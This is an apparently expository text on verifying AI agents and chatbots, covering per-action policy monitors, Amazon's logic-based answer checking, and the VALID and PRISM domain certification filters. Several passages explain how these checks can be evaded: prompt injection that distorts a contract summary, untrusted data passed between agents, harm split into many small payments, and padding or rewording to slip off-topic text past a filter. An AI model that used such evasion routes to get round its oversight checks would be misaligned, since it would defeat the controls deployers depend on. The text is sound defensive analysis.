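A policy that checks each action separately can allow harm that builds up over several. If it permits any payment up to $100, it also permits fifty payments of $100. The monitor theorem covers this case because it applies to policies on whole sequences of actions. A rule against spending more than $500 a day is decidable, and the monitor only has to keep a running total. But Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so the deployer has to add a running total separately.

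Labels help when information moves from one action to the next. For example, an agent may be permitted to read a salary file and to send emails. If an email contains text from the file, the label on that text lets the policy block the email when the recipient is not allowed to read the file.

With eleven tools, there are about 26 billion possible sequences of ten calls, even before counting different amounts and recipients, so no one can review each sequence individually. A general rule can cover billions of sequences, but only for a kind of harm that someone has thought of. Even a monitor that enforces a policy exactly will always allow harms that the policy omits.

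Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, a team of agents that call one another can lose control-flow integrity even if every agent has it individually. One tool that returns untrusted data is enough. An agent may include that data in a request to another agent, which trusts the request as if it came from a user. They propose sending instructions and data separately, so that the second agent's privileged model never sees the data. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the proposed defence. The proof for this defence covers hierarchical teams and assumes that the interpreter enforces the separation correctly.

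### Writing the policy and approving exceptions

Somebody has to write a policy for each tool, and *SPA* (2026) points out that security depends on each of these detailed policies being correct and complete. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that organisations with hundreds of tools end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies too. Policies are easier to manage in a narrow deployment. A refund agent that can look up an order, issue a refund or call a colleague needs only a few rules, and one person can read them all.

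When a policy blocks an action, the agent usually asks the user to approve it, and people who receive many such requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But if users approve 97% of requests without reading them, they also approve about 97% of the harmful ones. The guarantee for a blocked action therefore depends on how carefully the user reads the request.

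Anthropic has since made a mode with fewer manual approvals the default, and reports that this mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. Another option is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Other researchers try to make the requests rarer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that considers the policy when planning, so that fewer calls fail the policy check, and asks only about those that do. *APPA* (2026) sets out which approved steps could make a blocked action permissible, so that the agent need not give up. For a narrow deployment, it may be simpler to refuse blocked actions and send those cases to trained staff, as long as there are few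 enough cases for staff to read properly.

### Text that the agent shows the user

Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL does not inspect the agent's final answer. If a user asks for a summary of a supplier's contract, the quarantined model reads the contract and writes the summary, and text in the contract can distort the summary. The agent takes no forbidden action, but the user may then sign the contract or make a payment because of a false summary. The software could use CaMeL's labels to warn the user that the summary came from an untrusted file, but the labels do not indicate whether the summary is accurate.

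The monitor theorem explains why it is harder to add a check on the answer than a check on payments. Amer and colleagues treat delivering a text as an action, and it is the only action available to a chatbot that only answers questions. If the policy forbids delivering certain texts, the monitor has to identify them, which is the same problem a guard has to solve. The monitor can easily enforce a ban on particular phrases, but enforcing a ban on misleading advice requires a judgement about meaning.

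## Company policy answers checked by a logic solver

A chatbot's advice is easier to judge when a written policy determines the right answer, such as how much leave an employee gets. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, part of its AI platform Bedrock, that uses formal logic to compare a chatbot's answers with such policies. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Most of the public evidence about the service also comes from Amazon itself.

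### From a policy document to a verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper written mostly by Amazon staff, explain how the service works. The company first sets up its rules:

1. The software splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules.
2. The software merges variables that mean the same thing, such as "months employed" and "length of service".
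3. People review the rules, which they can read in structured English, and test them on examples. This step is optional.

The service then checks each answer:

1. Three language models separately translate the question and the chatbot's answer into the policy's variables. The facts given become premises, and what the answer asserts becomes the claim.
2. A program called a solver checks whether the three translations agree in meaning. If they don't, the service reports an ambiguous translation.
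3. If they agree, the solver tests the claim against the rules and premises and reports a result.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports its results but does not block anything, so the deployer's own software has to withhold answers that fail.

### A leave policy in logic

Suppose the policy reads "full-time staff with at least 12 months' service get 10 days". It needs three variables: isFullTime (true or false), tenureMonths and leaveDays (both whole numbers). The rule is

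if isFullTime and tenureMonths ≥ 12, then leaveDays = 10.

| Facts in the question | Chatbot's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months' service | 10 days | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months' service | 15 days | Invalid |
| 18 months' service | 10 days | Satisfiable |

For the first answer, the solver looks for a case that obeys the rule and fits the facts, but in which leaveDays is not 10. There is none, so the answer follows from the policy. For the second, it looks for a case under the same conditions in which leaveDays is 15. Again there is none, so the answer contradicts the policy.

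The third question leaves out whether the employee works full-time. A full-time employee would get 10 days, but a part-time one could get 5 without breaking the rule, so the solver can neither confirm nor refute the answer. The service returns both cases. The chatbot can use them to rewrite its answer as "10 days if you work full-time", which is valid.

The rule also does not specify what everyone else gets. If a full-time employee with 6 months' service asks, and the chatbot replies that they do not get the 10 days, the result is only "satisfiable". The solver uses only the written rules, so it cannot infer, as most readers would, that shorter service does not qualify. If the company means to exclude those employees, someone has to add a second rule.

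### Exact solving on an uncertain translation

If the solver reports "valid", the claim follows from the formulas, and the service lists the rules used so that another program can check the proof. The solver sometimes cannot finish, since no algorithm can decide every formula that multiplies whole-number variables. The service then reports that the input is too complex. The translations, however, are not guaranteed to be correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that translating questions and answers may introduce errors because language models do it.

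An example from An and colleagues shows why exact solving is useful. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the "final expense". Visitors may pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar and are sold in multiples of five, but using them reduces the senior discount to 25%. A senior has $35.40 for a low-season visit, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough. Two Claude models judged that answer correct, since the visit costs $35.75 without credits. The solver found that the visit costs $35.34 with 15 credits, so the senior has enough money.

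That result depends on the interpretation of "final expense" used in the translation. Amazon's version applies the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends on cash admission and credits. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125 instead, the same visit would cost $35.94 and the solver's counterexample would no longer hold. The solver's reasoning is exact under both interpretations, so it cannot determine which one the park intended.

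### What the 99% counts

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. In the stricter sense used for guards, a sound checker makes no wrong approvals.

The researchers used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents, adapted from a public dataset. 377 of the answers were correct and 186 were incorrect. They made most of the incorrect answers by editing correct ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim. They ran every pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody reviewed the translated policies beforehand. The table compares the service with language models that judged the answers directly.

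| Checker | Incorrect answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers confirmed, of 1,131 | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8% |
| Language model judge, three votes agree | 30 | 366 | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 7.3% |

The 99.4% soundness score reflects ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. But the service confirmed only 14.9% of the correct answers, and its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The advertised "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is therefore a poor description of these results, though AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% for soundness.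 An and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that in regulated industries a wrong approval is far worse than sending a correct answer back for rewriting or to a person.

The service approved about a fifth as many incorrect answers as Sonnet 4.5 and about a quarter as many correct ones. Of the service's approvals, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% of Sonnet 4.5's, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the safety gain in this test therefore came from approving fewer answers. The service still has one advantage over a judge, because a person can check the rules behind each approval.

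The 5.6% also depends on the mix of answers, a third of which were incorrect. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were incorrect and the service's error rates stayed the same, it would correctly approve 14.2% of all answers and wrongly approve 0.09%, so about 0.6% of its approvals would be wrong. But the error rates may well change, because edited answers may not resemble real chatbot mistakes, as An and colleagues note.

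### Reviewing the rules and rewriting the answers

Human review improved the results in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy. With automatically translated rules, the service confirmed 11 of 44 correct answers and approved 2 of 18 incorrect ones. After several hours of review, it confirmed 20 of the 44 and approved none of the 18. With only 18 incorrect answers tested, the zero-failure formula still gives an upper limit of 15% on the rate of wrong approvals, and the reviewers had held back only a third of the tests.

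Some of the problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight, and only the airline can decide that.

With reviewed policies from six businesses, rewriting also raised the share of answers that the service confirmed, from 9% to 46% after three rounds. However, the service itself checked the rewritten answers, and each rewrite gives it another chance to approve a wrong one. In a separate test, 14 questions had no answer in the source documents. After up to ten rewrites, the service approved an answer to one of them, while a language model judge approved answers to nine. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

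There is little outside evidence. *The cure?* (2025), by tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS, describes a trial with an invented insurer that covers damage by zombies and vampires. In one run, the service confirmed an answer about a client with 51 zombies. In another, it marked the answer ambiguous, although the questions differed only in one mistyped verb. This error is on the safe side, but it shows that a small change in wording can change the result.

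### Checking a translation by translating it back

Stanford researchers Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) measured the translation step separately in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They had language models turn 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, translate the logic back into English, and turn that English into logic again. A solver checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent.

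At first, 45–67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. When the versions differed, a language model looked for the step that had gone wrong and another call repaired it. After up to three rounds of repair, 79–95% passed. Common causes of the remaining failures were exceptions, nested conditions and thresholds that depend on another variable.

A translation can pass and still be unfaithful. A separate language model compared the original rules with the English versions and found a change of meaning in about 16% of those that passed, although that model is unreliable on legal text. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second translation will match the first. Amazon's comparison of three translations has a similar weakness, because all three models can misread a sentence in the same way.

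### Rules that suit the method and rules that resist it

Eligibility rules suit the method because they combine a few facts into a yes-or-no answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) recounts that researchers wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986. Tariffs also suit the method because they consist of thresholds and arithmetic.

Tax forms are close to ideal for turning into programs because each box holds a number or a simple choice, and official instructions explain how to fill it in. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for US forms. Programs written in a single pass got between 0% (a small open model) and 95% (GPT-6) of tax returns right. The researchers then ran the programs on returns with known answers, found the boxes with wrong values and had the model rewrite the code for those boxes. GPT-6's final program got all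 51 returns in a separate test set right, which supports an upper limit of about 6% on its error rate. With web search but no program, GPT-6 filled in only 66% of returns correctly.

Dosage tables also have the right form, but An and colleagues list numerical tables as hard to translate without human review. A deployer can instead enter the table as data and have ordinary code look up the dose. A solver is more useful when several written conditions interact.

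Contracts are harder because they rely on unwritten assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether statements follow from clauses in real confidentiality agreements. One clause covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most lawyers would presumably agree that this includes spoken information, but strict logic requires the extra premise that speech is a form of disclosure. Even annotators trained in formal reasoning disagreed on 19% of the cases.

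With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of five models, translation plus a solver classified 74.5% of the statements correctly. Always picking the most common label would have scored 48%, and three of the five models did no better than about that. The solver made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more cautious. The model alone accepted a statement that the clause left open in 20.3% of all cases, compared with 3.9% with the solver.

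The method does not work for vague standards, such as "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" (*interwhen*, 2026). Rules can partly encode exceptions that depend on judgement. For example, if a manager may grant extra leave in exceptional circumstances, a rule can require the manager's approval, and the solver can then reject an answer that promises the leave without it. But the manager still has to decide what counts as exceptional.

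### Flawed rules with proofs attached

Suppose the translated leave policy requires 2 months of employment where the original document requires 12. The service will confirm that an employee who has worked for three months gets 10 days of leave, and it will cite the rule that supports the answer. It will make the same mistake for every such employee, and staff may trust the result more because it comes with a proof.

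Such errors are easy to miss. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a language model translated four statements of rules into code. Three of the translations ran and looked right but were wrong, and one of those contained a check that every case would pass.

The usual reply is that people can inspect explicit rules. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) argue in *PolicyGuard* that when a language model judges a document directly, its policy logic stays implicit, which makes decisions hard to inspect, update and test. A reviewer who spots a mistaken "2 months" in an explicit rule can correct it once for everybody. Software can also generate scenarios from the rules, such as a full-time employee who gets 10 days after two months, for a reviewer to check. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with these scenarios,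 then testing the translation with sample questions and answers.

The solver can also find contradictions. Ryanair's policy first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later allows them for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned these into two conflicting rules. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that didn't test for contradictions could have confirmed both "you get a refund" and "you don't". Amazon's service tests for them first and reported this case as "impossible".

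This reply is convincing for a policy of 20 rules, but less so for a long one. An and colleagues got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document, and few reviewers would read that many with care. Missing rules are harder to find than wrong ones, because scenarios generated from the rules cannot reveal an exception that the rules lack. Amazon's software helps by showing which statements in the document each rule covers, so a reviewer can look for statements that no rule covers. Cases that people have already decided, like the worked tax returns, are a better test because they do not depend on the translation.

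### What a valid result leaves unchecked

A valid result covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may mark the statement as valid. The service also doesn't check the facts a user provides. If an employee falsely claims to work full-time, it marks an answer of 10 days of leave as valid, so the software that books the leave has to check the personnel records.

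The service also does not protect against prompt injection. The solver's proof holds for any formulas, but language models produce those formulas from text that an attacker may have written, so the answer as a whole has no guarantee that covers every prompt. The measured error rates only show average performance on one test set. Translation is less of a problem for agents' tool calls, which already have named inputs. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Greenlight, a service with which Amazon has begun to check those calls too.

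The service also does not check text unrelated to the policy. If a chatbot that answers questions about leave gave the right number of days and then added a poem criticizing the company, the solver would still confirm the number. AWS advises customers to use a separate filter to keep a chatbot on topic.

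## A medical chatbot certified to stay on its subject

Emde and colleagues developed VALID, a method that filters a chatbot's output to keep it on its subject and provides a proven guarantee. For any given off-topic text, the deployer can calculate an upper limit on the probability that the chatbot will produce it, whatever the user types. They call this domain certification. VALID lets the chatbot write full paragraphs, so it suits jobs for which a fixed list of answers would be too restrictive. They tested it mainly on a chatbot for medical questions.

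### How the filter works

VALID uses two language models. The large one, L, receives the user's prompt x and writes the answers. The small one, G, is the guide. Its developers train it only on text about the permitted subject, and it never receives the prompt. The system handles each request as follows:

1. L writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives exactly this answer to this prompt.
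3. The guide computes G(y), its own probability for the same text.
4. The software accepts the answer if log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a threshold set by the deployer.
5. If the answer fails, L writes another. After T failures, the system abstains.

The ratio is small for ordinary medical text because both models give it a fairly high probability. It is large for a plan to commit tax fraud because L can write one fluently, but the guide's training data contains nothing like it.

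The threshold grows with N because the ratio also grows with N. In an example from Emde and colleagues, L gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives it 0.05 if the text is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. Each token therefore multiplies the ratio by 2 in on-topic text and by 10 in off-topic text. A fixed threshold of one million would pass a five-token off-topic answer, whose ratio is 100,000, and reject a twenty-token on-topic answer, whose ratio is 1,048,576.

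A deployer could avoid all this by having a small specialist model answer the questions, but its answers would be poor. On a toy task of sorting numbers, a model trained only on that task produced valid output 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for a larger general model.

### Why no prompt can exceed the limit

Take one forbidden text y and suppose the system makes a single attempt. If y fails the test for the attacker's prompt, the system cannot output it, so its probability is zero. If y passes, the test itself guarantees that L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and the system outputs y exactly as often as L writes it. The same limit therefore holds in both cases. Each further attempt adds at most the same amount again, so with M for the whole system,

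M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the guarantee holds for every prompt. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L very likely to write y, the ratio also rises, and the filter rejects y. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". If the user tells the chatbot to repeat the sentence, L is almost certain to write it, and the filter is likely to reject it. If the user asks which animal drinks milk, L is less likely to write that exact sentence, and the filter may accept it.

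Earlier certificates against hostile prompts were narrower. According to Emde and colleagues, a 2024 method by Kumar and colleagues covers prompts that differ from a given one by a few substituted tokens, and work by Casadio and colleagues covers small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. Neither guarantee applies when an attacker writes an entirely new prompt.

### A worked example

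Suppose a forbidden answer has 50 tokens, k is 5 and T is 1. The guide gives the answer an average probability of 2^−5.5 per token, or about 1 in 45. Then

G(y) = 2^(−5.5 × 50) = 2⁻²⁷⁵  
limit = 2^(5 × 50) × 1 × 2⁻²⁷⁵ = 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million.

For a medical answer with an average probability of 1 in 8 per token, the same formula gives a limit of 2¹⁰⁰. A limit above 1 has no effect, which is what the deployer wants for a legitimate answer.

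The limit for the forbidden answer depends heavily on its length:

| Length in tokens | Limit on one exact text | Number of such texts whose limits add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 32 |
| 50 | 3 in 100 million | 34 million |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10¹⁵ |

Short answers get weak certificates. Emde and colleagues focused on answers of at least 10 tokens, arguing that modern chatbots are wordy. They also removed off-topic answers that could pass as medical, such as "10 million people every year". These choices are reasonable for a test, but users can ask a chatbot for answers shorter than 10 tokens.

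### The same advice in other words

The limit applies to one exact text, but the same advice on tax fraud can be worded in many ways. *HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) describes a tool for recording all the correct translations of a sentence, and reports that ordinary sentences have billions. If the 50-token answer has a billion rewordings, each with a limit of 3 in 100 million, the union bound adds up to 30. Since this is more than 1, the certificate places no limit on the chance that the chatbot gives the advice in some form.

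The chatbot could give the advice every time without violating the certificate. If an attacker's prompt makes L choose among those billion wordings with equal probability, each has a probability of one in a billion. This is below each wording's limit, so the filter accepts all of them. In the worked example, the filter accepts any wording to which L gives an average probability of 0.71 or less per token, and models often produce text with a lower average than that.

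The guide usually gives off-topic text a much lower probability than in this example, and the filter then rejects most of it. But an attacker could ask for an eccentric style, which would make each wording less likely without making the advice less likely. Emde and colleagues point out that to get a particular text past the filter, an attacker must find a prompt that makes the text *less* probable. This would hinder an attacker who needs one exact text much more than one who would accept any version. Their experiments used ordinary prompts from public datasets, so they do not show how well such an attack would work.

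Padding can also get off-topic text past the filter, because the test averages over the whole answer. Suppose a 500-token answer contains 450 tokens of medical text, with a ratio of 2 per token, and 50 tokens of tax advice, with a ratio of 500. The logarithm of the ratio averages 1.8 per token, well below the threshold of 5, so the filter accepts the answer. Checking each sentence separately would catch the tax advice, but certificates for single sentences are weaker because the texts are shorter.

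### One forbidden answer a year

Emde and colleagues informally describe a certified model as one with a proved limit on the probability of "an output outside its designated target domain". Their formal definition is narrower. A model has a domain certificate at level ε if each forbidden text, taken separately, has a probability of at most ε.

Because of this difference, the recommended ε of about 10⁻⁹ does not ensure that the deployer with 315 million requests a year will see at most one forbidden answer a year. If the forbidden advice can be worded in a billion ways, that would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

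The certificate also covers only the forbidden texts in the deployer's sample. For the medical chatbot, these were answers to general-knowledge questions. An attacker is more likely to want other text, and the limit for that text may be higher than any in the sample.

The certificate is more useful if the deployer has a particular text in mind, such as a page of a confidential report. One run of the guide gives the limit for that page. This use is close to the method's original purpose, since VALID adapts a copyright protection technique from Vyas, Kakade and Barak's *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They note that wording is crucial in copyright, whereas leaking someone's diagnosis violates privacy however the model phrases it. Harmful advice is also harmful however it is phrased.

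Exact wording can be too narrow a test even for copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all copies within five edits of a passage and calculates the exact text's share of the total. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the copyright standard of Vyas and colleagues and still enable users to copy text word for word.

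### Limits that cover every wording

The copyright method can limit a whole set of texts at once. Vyas and colleagues compare their model with a "safe" model that never had access to the protected work. If no text is more than 2^K times as likely under their model as under the safe one, then adding up over any set of texts gives

probability of the set ≤ 2^K × the safe model's probability of the set.

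Nobody has to count the rewordings, because the safe model's probabilities for all texts add up to 1.

The same sum applies to VALID, but the factor is very large because the threshold grows with answer length. For 50-token answers and k = 5, the factor is 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵. The total limit falls below 1 only if the guide would generate a forbidden answer of that length less than once in 10⁷⁵ attempts.

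A fixed threshold would help, but not enough. If on-topic answers have a ratio of 2 per token, a 50-token answer has a ratio of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and the filter must allow ratios at least that high. To limit the total probability of forbidden answers to one in a million, the guide would have to produce them less than once in 10²¹ attempts. No attacker can influence the guide, so its developers could estimate this rate by sampling from it, but they would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples with no forbidden answers.

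*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares several full-sized models to limit the risk from whole sets of answers. Its algorithm picks one model at random to write an answer. It accepts the answer readily if the other models give it a similar probability, and rarely if only one model was likely to write it. After rejecting R answers, it abstains. For any set of unsafe answers, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, where s is a number the deployer chooses. If s is 2, R is 10, and the two safest models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, in any wording, to some prompt, the combined system's chance is at most 10 in a million.

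This guarantee assumes that enough of the models are safe for the given prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks work on many models at once, and expect their method to be more useful against a hidden fault planted in one model. Even harmless models may rarely agree closely enough, in which case the system often abstains. A hostile prompt cannot affect VALID's guide, which never receives it, but in exchange VALID's limit applies only to single texts.

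### The medical experiment

Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the large model and a guide with 184 million parameters, about one fortieth as many. They trained the guide from scratch on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset based on biomedical research papers, and then on answers written by Llama. Training took about two hours on eight high-end processors. The forbidden texts came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with the medical topics removed.

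They set k so that the filter rejected 10% of the valid medical answers. At that setting, 95% of the off-topic texts had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. They got the same result in two other tests, where the permitted subjects were Shakespeare's plays and computer science news. For the median off-topic text in the medical test, the limit was about 10²⁴ times smaller than Llama's own probability of writing that text in reply to an ordinary question.

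The filter also did well as a plain classifier. At its best setting, it rejected 99% of the off-topic texts and 1% of the medical ones.

A domain certificate is harder to get than these figures suggest, because the worst text in the sample determines it. A certificate at 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of valid answers. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false rejection rate at most settings, while raising the limit only fivefold.

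To measure usefulness, Emde and colleagues had the model answer PubMedQA test questions with yes, no or maybe. They counted an answer as correct only if the filter also accepted the dataset's written explanation. The score fell from 73.4% without a filter to 66.7% with a certificate at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. This means the filter rejected the explanations for about 9% of the questions the model got right at the looser level and 35% at the stricter one. The test did not grade explanations written by the model.

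These questions closely resembled the guide's training data. On medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, the score was only 37.1% at an ε of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difference between the two kinds of question and expect that training the guide on exam-style answers would help. A hospital would face the same problem if its patients' questions did not read like research abstracts.

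### A guide that already knows the language

A guide built from scratch for a narrow subject is trained on little text. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, instead start with Llama-3.2-1B, which has already learned general English. It also gives off-topic text a high probability, so they train it further on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones to separate the two. They call the method PRISM and test four variants. PRISM-GA raises the guide's probability for medical text and lowers it for off-topic text. PRISM-BC turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score. PRISM-NPO and PRISM-DPO also keep the guide close to the original pretrained model.

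The table shows scores on the PubMedQA test with certificates at two levels. Without a filter, the model scored 73.4% when Emde and colleagues tested it and 72.5% when Zhang and colleagues did.

| Method | Certificate at 10⁻⁵ | Certificate at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, as first reported | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 32.3% | 14.3% |
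| PRISM-DPO | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The results in the two rows for VALID differ widely, even though Zhang and colleagues used the guide that Emde and colleagues had released. The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues added real and synthetic chatbot conversations to the sample of forbidden texts. A few difficult texts in the new sample would force a much stricter threshold. If this is the reason, a certificate "at 10⁻¹⁰" means little unless the deployer also states which forbidden texts it covers.

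PRISM also did better on unfamiliar material. On real conversations from a collection new to the guides, VALID had to reject more than half of the valid answers to certify any limit below 1. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC could do so while rejecting fewer than 20%. Zhang and colleagues then disguised 100 mathematics problems as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. VALID let 14% of them through, while PRISM-BC caught them all. By the zero-failure formula, catching all 100 supports an upper limit of 3% on PRISM-BC's miss rate for such problems.

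VALID and both of these PRISM variants rejected more valid answers when Llama wrote the answers itself, as it would in deployment. The table gives results for Llama's answers, using the thresholds that best separated medical from off-topic answers.

| Method | Off-topic answers that passed | Valid answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 1.5% | 8.6% |

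None of these misses violates a certificate, because each answer was improbable as an exact text, but they still matter to a deployer. If 1% of the 315 million requests a year were off topic, Llama answered them all, and PRISM-BC missed 1.5% of the answers, about 47,000 off-topic answers would reach users each year, even without an attack.

### What a classifier does to the bound

The proof of the limit requires only that G(y) be positive and not depend on the prompt. A classifier's score can meet this condition, so PRISM-BC still gives a valid limit for each text.

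A guide that is a language model has to divide a total probability of 1 among all possible texts, which is why summing over a set of texts works. Classifier scores do not add up to 1, so a classifier can give all billion rewordings the same score. A classifier also does not generate text, so its developers cannot sample from it to estimate how often it would produce something forbidden.

In return, the classifier can make the limits for off-topic texts extremely low. Zhang and colleagues report how much smaller each limit is than Llama's own probability on a logarithmic scale, with medians of 155 for VALID and 3,217 for PRISM-BC on off-topic texts from the datasets. Limits that small would stay negligible even when summed over any plausible number of rewordings, as long as the classifier scored every rewording as off topic.

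The guarantee therefore depends on the classifier. Whatever the prompt, the system will practically never output a text that the classifier scores as clearly off topic, but the limit may be useless for a forbidden text that the classifier mistakes for medicine. No prompt can switch PRISM-BC off, but it may err, and only testing can show how often. Its reliance on the classifier would also explain why its benchmark score is the same at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, since a stricter certificate doesn't lower the score once the classifier has separated the two kinds of text in the sample by such a wide margin.

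### Limiting false rejections instead

Some deployers may worry more about turning patients away. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters requests before the model writes anything, using the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt. It sets the threshold by split conformal prediction on M valid calibration requests, which limits the chance of refusing a valid request to ε + 1/(M + 1). With 999 calibration requests and ε at 1%, the limit is 1.1%.

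This guarantee limits the opposite error from VALID's, and only on average. It does not limit how many off-topic requests get through. In tests with Llama 2, the filter could catch 95% of off-topic requests without refusing any valid ones when the subjects were as different as travel and banking. When both the permitted and the forbidden requests were about banking, catching 95% meant refusing 18% of the valid ones. A medical chatbot that may discuss symptoms but not dosages would probably be closer to the second case.

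### On-topic answers that are wrong

The guide does not take the question as input, so it cannot be used to check whether an answer fits. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The filter might accept the same words as an answer to "How often should I shower?" In medicine, "two tablets every four hours" could be right for one drug and an overdose of another. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the question in its answer, so that the guide receives both. PRISM has the same weakness.

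A false medical statement can also closely resemble a true one. Emde and colleagues warn that their guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as advice to take a drug and advice to avoid it. They describe VALID as suited to "shushing" a model rather than aligning it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and having a Llama model write convincing explanations for the false versions. Given one true and one false explanation, PRISM-BC would rank the false one as more suspicious about 92% of the time, and VALID about 80%. However, the classifier may have learned something other than truth. Its off-topic training data included text by another Llama model, so if the true explanations came from the dataset, it could have told the two apart by Llama's style. Checking the facts in an answer requires a different method.

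### Newer models

Both teams certified Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues also tried a different guide, Qwen3-0.6B, and got similarly strong results. The proof applies to any large model, but the false rejection rate has to be measured again for each one.

Like constrained decoding, VALID needs the large model's token probabilities, which a supplier may not provide. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the software could treat the reasoning as part of the prompt, and the limit on the final answer would still hold. But the reasoning usually makes the final answer more predictable, which raises L(y|x) and leaves G(y) unchanged. The filter would then probably reject more valid answers, unless the deployer accepted a higher k, which weakens the certificates.

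## Removing doubtful claims from free-text answers

A medical chatbot that stays on its subject can still state a wrong dose. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed deleting doubtful claims from each answer. Their method, conformal factuality, guarantees that all the remaining claims are correct in at least a chosen share of answers, such as 90%. Like the robot planner, it sets a threshold by split conformal prediction, but it applies it to individual claims.

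### How the filter works

The system handles each question in five steps:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A second call to the model splits the answer into short claims.
3. The software samples five more answers to the same question, and a model counts how many of them support each claim. That count is the claim's score.
4. The software deletes every claim that does not score above a threshold.
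5. A last call joins the remaining claims into prose.

To set the threshold, people first label every claim in n calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the software records the highest score among its false claims, or minus infinity if it has none. It sorts these n scores and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before. By the ranking argument used for the robot, the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, in which case the filter deletes every false claim.

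Suppose a patient with a sprained ankle asks about ibuprofen, and the answer makes five claims:

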